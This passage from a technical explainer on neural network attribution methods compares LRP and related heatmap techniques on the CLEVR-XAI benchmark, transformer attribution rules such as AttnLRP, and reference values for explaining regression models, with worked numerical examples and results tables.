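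*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) presents a test that addresses both difficulties. The test pairs computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" The program that generates each question also identifies the objects it refers to, so the pixels that should receive relevance are known for every question. The set contains 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones.

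Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, an architecture for comparing objects in a scene, which answered 93.3% of the standard test questions correctly. They scored the heatmaps in two ways. *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. *Rank accuracy* is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. The table gives averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column counts relevance on any object in the scene, not just the target. Grad-CAM, in the bottom row, weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients.

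| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, z⁺-rule with z^B-rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The best configuration of LRP was the one that DTD prescribes. Arras and colleagues tried many variants of each method and reported the one that scored highest on this same benchmark, so the figures are somewhat inflated. But the tuning also helped the other methods. Integrated gradients would have scored only 0.27 on both measures with the usual black baseline.

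These results are evidence that the heatmap carries some information about the decision. The z⁺-rule put 85% of the relevance on one object among several, and the object varied with the question. On images where the network's confidence in its answer was very high, the figure rose to 90%. Arras and colleagues had not seen convergence to rank 1 impair the heatmaps of their 12-layer network, so they suggested that it might become dominant only in networks with very many layers. This conflicts with the earlier experiments, in which the z⁺-rule converged in a six-layer network.

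The benchmark also could not have detected the problem, because Arras and colleagues always explained the answer the network gave. They argue that similar heatmaps for different classes are unsurprising in an ordinary classifier, since it processes the image the same way for every class until the last layer. That is true of the activations, but the last layer weights the features differently for each class, and an explanation of one class should reflect those weights.

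### How the question reaches the heatmap

Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the set-up to test this, and their Relation Network reached 93.47% accuracy. They compared 1,000 heatmaps from the z⁺-rule after scaling them to run from 0 to 1. For each image, they explained the correct answer, a wrong answer of the same type (such as "cube" instead of "sphere"), and the correct answer to a different question.

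In the example images, changing the answer made no visible difference to the heatmap, while changing the question moved the relevance to other regions. Across the whole set, the differences were mostly small in both cases, but about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range when the question changed as when the answer did.

The convolutional layers turn the image into an 8 × 8 grid with 24 values at each position. The Relation Network forms all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of positions and appends a numerical summary of the question to each pair. Each pair passes through four fully connected layers, and the network adds up the results. Three more layers use the sum to score the possible answers.

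The question is therefore an input to the network, and it changes the activations in all the layers above the grid. Training adjusts the image and question parts together, so a position that matches the question produces stronger activations. The z⁺-rule uses these activations to calculate its fractions, so more relevance flows to the matching positions. Choosing a different answer to explain changes only where the relevance starts, not the activations, and the product of matrices loses the information about where it started.

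For example, suppose two positions contain objects A and B, each with activation 1, and two hidden neurons compute max(0, A + q_A − 1) and max(0, B + q_B − 1). A question about A sets q_A to 1 and q_B to 0, so only the first neuron is active. A question about B does the reverse. All the relevance that reaches the two objects therefore goes to the one in the question, whichever answer we explain.

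The question's influence is a legitimate part of the network's computation, though Sixt and Landgraf describe it as "information leakage". Their result explains how a heatmap can highlight the right object without showing what supports one answer over another. They point out that the heatmap would not change if someone altered the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube".

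The experiment is weaker evidence of insensitivity than the ImageNet tests. The evidence for both "cube" and "sphere" should lie on the object in the question, so even a correct heatmap might not move far. Sixt and Landgraf also ran the comparison only for the z⁺-rule, so we don't know how much another method's heatmap would have changed. In the ImageNet tests, the heatmaps of other methods did change when the class changed.

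*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes an interpretation that fits both sets of results, in which the heatmaps of modified backpropagation methods represent the input information the network uses in its decision rather than how much each input contributed. Such a heatmap could still reveal that a network relies on an artefact in the corner of an image, but it would not divide the output among the inputs, which DTD was meant to do.

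### Mixing rules by layer

DTD's developers had noticed part of the problem. In their 2017 tutorial, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf, they remarked that having fewer fully connected layers helps relevance stay connected to the explained concept. Later versions of LRP changed the rules instead. The 2019 overview of LRP combines LRP-0, which is essentially the z-rule, with the ε-rule and the γ-rule.

The γ-rule uses the search direction v_i = (1 + γ)·x_i for inputs with positive weights and v_i = x_i for the rest. For the neuron with weights (1, −1, 0.5), bias −0.5 and input (2, 1, 1), setting γ = 1 gives the direction (4, 1, 2). The sum of v_i·w_ij is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the neuron outputs 1, so subtracting a quarter of the direction from the input gives the root (1, 0.75, 0.5). The relevances are 1, −0.25 and 0.25. The second input's relevance is closer to zero than the −0.67 it gets under the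 z-rule, while the z⁺-rule makes it exactly zero.

This directly affects convergence. Suppose one upper neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the two neurons below it, another receives 1 and 1, and neither has a bias. The second neuron divides its relevance equally under every rule, but the first does not. The table shows how much of the difference between them would remain after five layers with the same matrix.

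| Rule | Fractions for the first neuron | Difference after one layer | Difference after five layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0 | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (1.2, −0.2) | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.03 |

LRP-0 preserves the difference in this example but can amplify it with other weights. If the second neuron's contributions were −1 and 3, the difference would double at every layer after the first. Because LRP-0 has no damping, it also lets noise through, which is the usual complaint about gradient × input. The γ-rule is a compromise whose strength can vary from layer to layer.

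Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used a simpler mixture and reported that their heatmaps did change with the explained class. Sixt and Landgraf describe this mixture as LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested it, along with another mixture with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutional layers, and agreed that randomizing VGG-16's parameters now changed the heatmaps.

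But they found that the heatmap changed mainly in local brightness. LRP-0 preserves class information down to the last convolutional layer, where that information determines how much relevance each position receives. Below that layer, the z⁺-rule turns the relevance at each position into a nearly fixed pattern. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 × 8 grid, the choice of class can brighten or darken 64 overlapping patches of the heatmap but has little influence on the detail within each patch.

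For a picture with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, this may be enough for the "cat" heatmap to highlight the left side and the "dog" heatmap the right. It is not enough if the evidence for two classes lies in the same place, for example when a network must distinguish two breeds of dog by their fur.

The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, even at this coarser level. The network averages its last feature maps over the whole image before its only fully connected layer, so the ordinary gradient is the same at all 7 × 7 positions. On such a small grid, a few 3 × 3 filters can also mix relevance across nearly the whole image, and the patterns converge globally again.

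These results are for mixtures with the αβ-rule. Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ-rule, which allows some negative relevance in the convolutional layers and should therefore converge more slowly, by an amount that depends on γ and the network. The γ-rule also does not guarantee that relevances are never negative, so its heatmaps are not consistent in the original sense.

Mixing rules did not improve scores on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues used the ε-rule in the last three layers and the z⁺-rule below, and their scores were equal to or slightly lower than those of the z⁺-rule alone. Using the ε-rule in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse. But the benchmark only measures whether the relevance is on the right object, so a heatmap doesn't score higher if it also responds to the answer.

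Another remedy is to subtract the heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the class of interest. This removes what the two heatmaps share, so the result differs between classes. Sixt and colleagues point out that the layers below still converge, so subtraction only magnifies the small difference that remains.

### Are randomization tests fair?

The standard objection to this family of methods has become that they fail such tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists this as their typical failure and gives guided backpropagation as the example. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom also developed DTD, dispute how much these failures prove.

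They start from two kinds of test that rank the methods differently. When they replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy and recorded how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP matched the changes much better than gradient × input or integrated gradients did. Tests that randomize the network's parameters reverse this ranking. CLEVR-XAI shows a similar conflict, since Grad-CAM had passed the test by Adebayo and colleagues but came last in the table above.

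One reason is the similarity measure. For the same small patch in two heatmaps A and B, SSIM is the product of two fractions:

(2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is the average relevance in the patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two heatmaps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the heatmaps are independent noise, σ_AB is zero on average and the second fraction is tiny. A method that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep rectified networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may be unrelated to the randomized parameters.

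The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. Binder and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor, which stays intact, and a classifier on top of it, which receives random parameters. If the extractor does not respond to a pixel, no classifier on top of it can either. A correct heatmap therefore gives that pixel zero both before and after randomization, so some similarity between the two heatmaps is a sign of accuracy.

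One experiment randomized all the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth. The heatmaps were computed with the z^B-rule at the input, the γ-rule in the middle layers, with γ falling from 1 to 0.01, and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. Water and grass remained irrelevant, and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball kept their relevance. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, randomizing a single layer left many of the class scores close to their old values, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong.

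These are good reasons not to rank attribution methods by their SSIM after randomization. But Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a heatmap should depend on the network's parameters, and their argument about unresponsive pixels explains only part of the similarity. Suppose the extractor passes on x₁ and x₂ but ignores x₃, and one class score equals x₁ while another equals x₂. In both heatmaps, x₃ correctly gets zero. But all the relevance should move from x₁ to x₂ when the heatmap explains the second class instead of the first, and the argument does not justify a method that leaves it on x₁.

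The criticism also does not apply to the strongest evidence against the z⁺-rule. Sixt and colleagues kept the network intact when they explained a random class, and noise cannot account for an SSIM close to 1. Their cosine test used neither SSIM nor random parameters. The blurring test supports the view that LRP heatmaps mark regions the network uses, but in a photograph of a single object, a heatmap that marked the same regions for every class could also do well.

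## Transformers: networks that are not purely rectified

DTD's derivation relies on neurons that never output less than zero, are linear wherever they are active, and have a root within reach. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers, break these conditions. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image. Each token has its own list of activations, which the layers update step by step. Four kinds of operation cause problems for DTD:

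- **Attention** passes information between tokens. Token j receives a weighted sum of values x_i from the other tokens, y_j = Σ_i p_ij·x_i. This looks like a linear layer, but the attention weights p_ij also depend on the input, so attention multiplies two activations.
- **Softmax** turns raw scores q_ij into attention weights, p_ij = exp(q_ij) / Σ_i′ exp(q_i′j). Every weight depends on every score, and no weight ever reaches zero, so softmax has no root. (Each score is itself a product of a "query" from token j and a "key" from token i.)
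- **Layer normalization**, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation, which is a statistic of the input.
- **Activation functions** such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, can output negative values. A positive weight can then make a negative contribution.

### Dividing a product

If y = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6. The derivative with respect to a is 3, so gradient × input assigns a relevance of 3·2 = 6 to a. It also assigns 6 to b, so the total is 12, twice the output.

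The sum of gradient × input measures how fast the output grows when all inputs grow by the same factor. In a rectified network without biases, the output grows by that factor too, so the sum equals the output. When two inputs a and b are multiplied, increasing both by 1% increases their product by about 2%, so the sum is twice the output. LayerNorm's output hardly changes when all its inputs grow by the same factor, so the relevances sum to almost zero.

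An expansion at a root does conserve relevance here, but it always assigns all of it to one factor. At the root (0, 3), the slopes are 3 and 0, so the relevances are (6, 0). At the root (2, 0), the relevances are (0, 6). No root gives both factors a share, because wherever a is zero, the slope with respect to b is also zero.

Researchers had met this problem in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word. An LSTM contains gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule for these products that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Intuitively, a gate controls the flow of information but is not information itself. The rule gave better results than a gradient-based method on a five-class sentiment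 task. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) justifies it with DTD and also lists rules that share relevance proportionally or equally.

That argument is less convincing for attention. When a model answers a question by finding the right word in a text, much of what needs explaining is why it selected that word, which the attention weights determine.

The main alternative is to give each factor half, here 3 and 3. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that these are the Shapley values for a baseline of zero. Both factors start at zero. If a changes first, it adds nothing because b is still zero, and b then adds 6. In the other order, a adds 6 and b adds nothing, so each averages 3.

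Products also break the equivalence between the ε-rule and gradient × input that holds in rectified networks, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) notes.

### Combining relevance with attention maps

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application of LRP to transformers, used relevance to find which attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) mattered. It therefore traced relevance back only as far as the heads, not to the input.

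Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, took relevance through all the layers. They start from a general formula that they attribute to DTD:

R_i = Σ_j x_i · ∂y_j/∂x_i · R_j / y_j

This rule computes gradient × input within a layer and rescales it by the relevance from the layer above. In linear layers, it keeps only the positive contributions, as the z⁺-rule does. These include the product of a negative activation and a negative weight, since activations can be negative.

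The formula that doubles the relevance of a product also becomes unstable at skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the two branches contribute 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, but they receive relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues therefore divide the total between the branches in proportion to the absolute values of their relevances, so each gets about 0.5. The same correction changes the relevances in the product example from 6 and 6 to 3 and 3. It restores conservation, but it does not follow from any Taylor expansion, and it gives positive relevance to a branch that lowered the output.

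To produce the final heatmap, the method takes each attention weight's relevance in every block of layers, multiplies it by the gradient with respect to that weight, keeps the positive results, and averages them over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix to each block's matrix of averages and multiplies the matrices of all blocks together. The resulting scores rank the tokens but aren't shares of the network's output.

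Chefer and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ViT-base, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Their method scored 17.0%, ahead of the LRP variant that stops at the heads (19.6%), attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps alone (20.1%), Grad-CAM (34.1%) and LRP continued to the input (41.9%). The last score was almost the same whether they explained the predicted class or the true one, so LRP was insensitive to the class in this transformer too.

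Removing the gradient from the method raised its score only to 18.2%. The published comparison doesn't include a version without the relevance, so it doesn't show how much DTD contributed. According to Achtibat and colleagues, later work by the same group dropped the relevance and weighted attention by its gradient alone, which improved the explanations of attention between two sequences.

### Holding the attention weights constant

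Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, returned to conservation. Their method, conservative propagation, treats the attention weights p_ij as constants when it computes an explanation. Attention is then a linear layer, and the z-rule applies with p_ij as the weight:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·p_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′·p_i′j]·R_j

This is the LSTM rule again, with all the relevance going to the values and none to the weights.

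They treat LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant for the same reason. They prove that gradient × input preserves only the fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance at a LayerNorm, where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains. Implementing both rules takes little code, because it only requires telling the software to ignore gradients through the attention weights and standard deviations, then computing gradient × input as usual.

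Ali and colleagues tested attribution methods on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. They added tokens from most to least relevant, recorded the probability of the correct class, and scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. On short movie reviews (SST-2), gradient × input scored 0.847 and conservative propagation, which combines a LayerNorm rule with an attention rule, scored 0.908. The LayerNorm rule alone scored 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855. On longer reviews (IMDB), the attention rule alone scored 0.911, slightly below gradient × input at 0.920, but both rules together scored 0.939. The combination was best on every dataset, but most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule rather than the attention rule's treatment of products.

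### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well, which conservative propagation leaves with none. They derive their rules from a Taylor expansion, but they write it differently from the original DTD:

f(x) = Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (at x̃) · x_i + leftover

Each slope multiplies the whole input x_i rather than the difference x_i − x̃_i. The leftover contains all the other terms, including the approximation error. The expansion point x̃ no longer has to be a root, so each rule must also specify how to handle the leftover.

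| Operation | Expansion point | Leftover | Resulting rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear layer | Any | Absorbs relevance, like a bias | ε-rule |
| Softmax | The actual input | Absorbs relevance | R(q_i) = q_i·[R(p_i) − p_i·Σ_i′ R(p_i′)] |
| Product of two factors | The actual input | Left out or divided equally | Half to each factor |
| Division by the standard deviation | Zero | Left out or divided equally | All relevance passes straight down |

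Activation functions such as GELU need no expansion. They have one input, which receives all the relevance.

For y = a·b with a = 2 and b = 3, expanding at the actual input gives a term of 6 for each factor and a leftover of −6. Dividing the leftover equally between the factors reduces each term to 3, while leaving it unassigned gives gradient × input, or 6 each. The equal split therefore comes from how the leftover is treated, not from the expansion itself.

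Achtibat and colleagues give a reason for treating softmax differently from a product. Softmax outputs 1/N for each of N scores even when all the scores are zero, which acts like a built-in bias, whereas a product of zeros is zero, so no relevance should be left over. For normalization, they expand at zero because the leftover term in an expansion at the actual input would absorb nearly all the relevance. The expansion at zero is very inaccurate. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the linear term is 1,000 times the actual output. The expansion identifies which input should receive the relevance, but the amount comes from requiring that relevance be conserved. The derivation mostly justifies a rule that Ali and colleagues had already found to work.

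To see how the attention rules differ, suppose a token attends to two others with values 4 and 8 and scores 1.10 and 0. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Method | Value 4 | Value 8 | Score 1.10 | Score 0 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | 0 | 4.18 |
| Conservative propagation | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

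The first score gets negative relevance because raising it would move attention towards the smaller value and lower the output. Conservative propagation misses this effect. AttnLRP includes it, but more than half of the relevance stays in the softmax's leftover. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, as one can with relevance assigned to a bias. AttnLRP's numbers here are exactly half those from gradient × input. This matters in a full network because a skip connection carries other relevance around the attention layer without halving it.

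The softmax rule also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances of the scores change from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38. The z-rule had the same weakness when pixel values were shifted.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several models. For the first three columns below, they replaced tokens or patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. The last two columns give the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lay in the marked answer. Higher is better in every column.

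| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Conservative propagation, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
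| Conservative propagation, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The γ-rule accounts for almost all of the improvement in the vision transformer. Switching conservative propagation from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's new rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues used the γ-rule there because it reduced visible noise, and they say tuning γ remains crucial. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the ε-rule for those.

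The new attention rules made more difference in the language models. The gain was largest in Mixtral, which also uses softmax to route each token to specialized subnetworks. But when Achtibat and colleagues measured the overlap between positive relevance and the marked answer in Mixtral, AttnLRP scored 0.72, lower than the 0.83 scored by AtMan, a method that suppresses tokens and records the effect.

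### Later tests on language models

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found a different ranking again when they tested subject-verb agreement in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", the model must choose "are" over "is", and the relevance should fall on "keys". They attributed the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms to the input words, using 29,000 samples from real texts.

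They added ALTI-Logit, a method from outside the LRP family, to the comparison. It also divides the output score and treats attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the fully connected layers. The table gives the share of samples in which one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject. "LRP" here means the rules of Ali and colleagues.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
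| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

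AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both methods that hold the attention weights constant. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the two architectures share most of their components. This result makes it hard to recommend one set of rules for all transformers. A Taylor argument doesn't help, because it would lead to the same rules for both model families.

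The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so by using the subject. An automatic parser identified the subjects and made some errors, but these should affect all the methods.

Arras and colleagues also found a simpler way to compute AttnLRP. They replace each product a·b with two halves, 0.5·a·b + 0.5·a·b, and have the software ignore gradients through the second half. The output stays the same but every gradient halves, so gradient × input gives 3 and 3 in our example. On BERT base, this method ran almost twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

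*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the equal split itself because it violates implementation invariance, meaning that networks computing the same function can get different attributions. For 2·3·4 = 24, the three factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes 2·3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 3·4 first. AttnLRP's general formula for N factors would give 8 to each, provided the software treats the product as a single operation.

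To test this on data, You et al. built two networks for handwritten digits with identical weights but grouped the matrix products in attention differently. They left out the softmax so that the products could be grouped either way. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary transformers have a softmax between the products and don't allow this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects them.

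You and colleagues then compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is missing. They used BERT base, fine-tuned on movie reviews. The perturbation score in the table again compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and a higher score is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, perturbation | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, perturbation |
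| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST. Switching the rule off in individual layers helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that an expansion at the actual scores is not very informative when the scores are large but similar, because removing a token then has an effect far beyond the range where the expansion is accurate.

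But leave-one-out is a questionable standard for a method that divides up the output. For y = a·b, it credits each factor with the full output of 6, as gradient × input does, and if two words carry the same information, it may credit neither. Both LRP variants also beat leave-one-out on the perturbation test. The safer conclusion is that propagating relevance through softmax hasn't shown a consistent benefit in BERT, despite AttnLRP's large gains on LLaMa 2 and Mixtral.

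Accounting for word order may also improve explanations. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a transformer needs positional encodings, which mark each token's position. Ali and colleagues explained the combined vector for word and position without separating the two. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds rules that assign relevance to the positional encodings and reports that including this relevance can greatly improve explanations. It keeps the existing attention rules, so it doesn't settle the dispute over products and softmax.

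### Relevance inside the model

Some recent work uses the relevances of hidden neurons instead of the final heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a neuron in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold places. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons influence the output, but changing both at once doesn't show how much the cold-places neuron mattered.

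Circuit discovery does this more systematically, by searching for the components of a model that carry out a particular task. Researchers can replace a component's activation with its value for a different prompt and measure the effect, but doing so for every component of a large model takes too long. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect with a first-order Taylor expansion, multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. The second prompt serves as the reference point, and it has a clearer meaning than most DTD roots because the researcher chooses it to isolate a particular difference, such as a changed name.

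*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's modified gradient × input to transformers that forecast time series and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples. It uses this average in place of the expected squared gradient, the quantity on which sensitivity analysis is based. Absolute relevances don't add up to the forecast, so this use doesn't directly rely on conservation, the property that motivated most of the transformer rules.

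## Predicted quantities: choosing the value an explanation starts from

DTD measures relevance relative to an output of zero. For a detector such as the digit network, whose targets are 0 and 100, zero means that the object is absent. In regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a price, an energy or a temperature, zero may be arbitrary or irrelevant. For example, people asking about a house's predicted price usually want to know why it is higher than the price of the house next door, not why it is above zero.

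In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) use the term "reference value", written ỹ, for the output level that the user wants to compare the prediction with, and argue that it should be part of the user's question. They also point out that a regression output usually has a unit. If the relevances add up to a price in dollars, each one is an amount in dollars, so conservation matters more in regression than for class scores, where people often look only at the ranking of the inputs.

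Sometimes the comparison is only implied. Samek and colleagues explain that a network predicts a low strength for a sample of concrete because it contains little cement and its age is below average, though plenty of blast furnace slag partly compensates. "Little" and "below average" are relative to a typical sample. Other outputs have a natural zero. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies LRP to predicted changes in muscle activation, where zero means no change.

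### One gap, several attributions

The model f = 3·x₁ + x₂ outputs 50 for the input (10, 20). An explanation that starts from an output of zero attributes 30 to x₁ and 20 to x₂. If the user instead asks why the output is 50 rather than 40, only the difference of 10 needs explaining.

We can scale the ordinary attribution down so that it sums to the gap, which gives (6, 4). Or we can compare the input with a specific case whose output is 40, such as (10, 10). Both inputs have the same x₁, so x₂ receives the whole gap and the attribution is (0, 10).

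Both attributions add up to 10, but they explain different comparisons. Scaling assumes that the inputs share the last 10 units in the same proportions as the first 40. For this model, this is equivalent to comparing with (8, 16), where both inputs are a fifth lower. If f is a price and (10, 10) describes a similar item priced at 40, only the attribution (0, 10) explains why one item costs more than the other.

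Every point on the line 3·x₁ + x₂ = 40 has the right output, so the reference value alone doesn't determine the attribution.

| Choice | Reference input | R₁ | R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale the ordinary attribution | (8, 16) | 6 | 4 |
| Use a case with the same x₁ | (10, 10) | 0 | 10 |
| Use the nearest point with an output of 40 | (7, 19) | 9 | 1 |
| Subtract 20 from each ordinary attribution | (6.67, 20) | 10 | 0 |

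All four reference inputs are roots of f − 40, so choosing between them is again the problem of choosing a root. But in regression the user may have a reason to prefer one. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution is ill-defined without a specified baseline, even for very simple models, because the baseline is part of the attribution task rather than of the model.

### Why subtracting the reference value is not enough

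Explaining g(x) = f(x) − ỹ, the obvious way to include ỹ, only lowers the output neuron's bias in a neural network. DTD's rules leave negative biases out of their fractions, so every layer divides relevance in the same proportions as before and the heatmap is only scaled down. In the linear example, the inputs receive (6, 4). The ε-rule includes the bias, so it still gives the inputs (30, 20) and leaves −40 unassigned.

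Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show why this can be misleading. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the price is the higher bid. Counted from zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450, since either bidder alone would have raised the price well above zero. If the seller could instead keep the item, and it is worth 1,000, the gain from selling is only 100. The first bidder is responsible for all of it, because the second bid less than 1,000. Scaling the original Shapley values to sum to 100 would still give the second bidder 41.

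Classifying whether the price is above 1,000 doesn't help either. Many functions cross 1,000 at the same point as the price P. One of them, tanh(P − 1000) + 1000, never exceeds 1,001, so explaining it would not show the size of the gain.

### Clipping, retraining and restructuring

Shapley values and integrated gradients can explain any function, but they need a reference input where g is zero. The user can choose one, or average the explanations over several. Letzgus and colleagues also suggest clipping the function:

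g⁺(x) = max(0, f(x) − ỹ)

If f is zero at the original baseline, g⁺ is zero there too, so the baseline remains usable. This works only when ỹ lies between zero and f(x); a mirrored version handles negative outputs. In the auction, the clipped Shapley values are 100 and 0, as intended. In the linear example, they are 5 and 5 because neither input's contribution reaches 40 alone, while clipped integrated gradients gives 6 and 4. Clipping removes the need for a new reference input, but the attributions still depend on the method.

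Methods that propagate relevance don't need a reference input, but they depend on how the network represents its function. Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to change that representation.

**Retraining** fits a new network to f(x) − ỹ, using examples whose outputs fall within a relevant range. Training must keep the output bias fixed, or the network could subtract ỹ from the bias and leave the explanation unchanged. Each reference value needs its own training run. The new network may also rely on different features from the original, so its explanation could hide a fault in the original or show one the original doesn't have.

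**Restructuring** rewrites the top of the network without training. It requires a ReLU layer followed by a linear output layer, and spreads the reference value over the hidden activations x_j:

y − ỹ = Σ_j (x_j − x̃_j)·w_j + b, with Σ_j x̃_j·w_j = ỹ

Many choices of x̃_j satisfy this. Letzgus and colleagues use x̃_j = max(0, x_j − t), with one value of t for the whole layer. The remaining activation, x_j − x̃_j, is the smaller of x_j and t. This caps large activations, which tend to represent coarse effects, at t and leaves smaller ones unchanged.

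The auction price can be written as a network with three hidden neurons:

½·max(0, x₁ + x₂) + ½·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½·max(0, x₂ − x₁)

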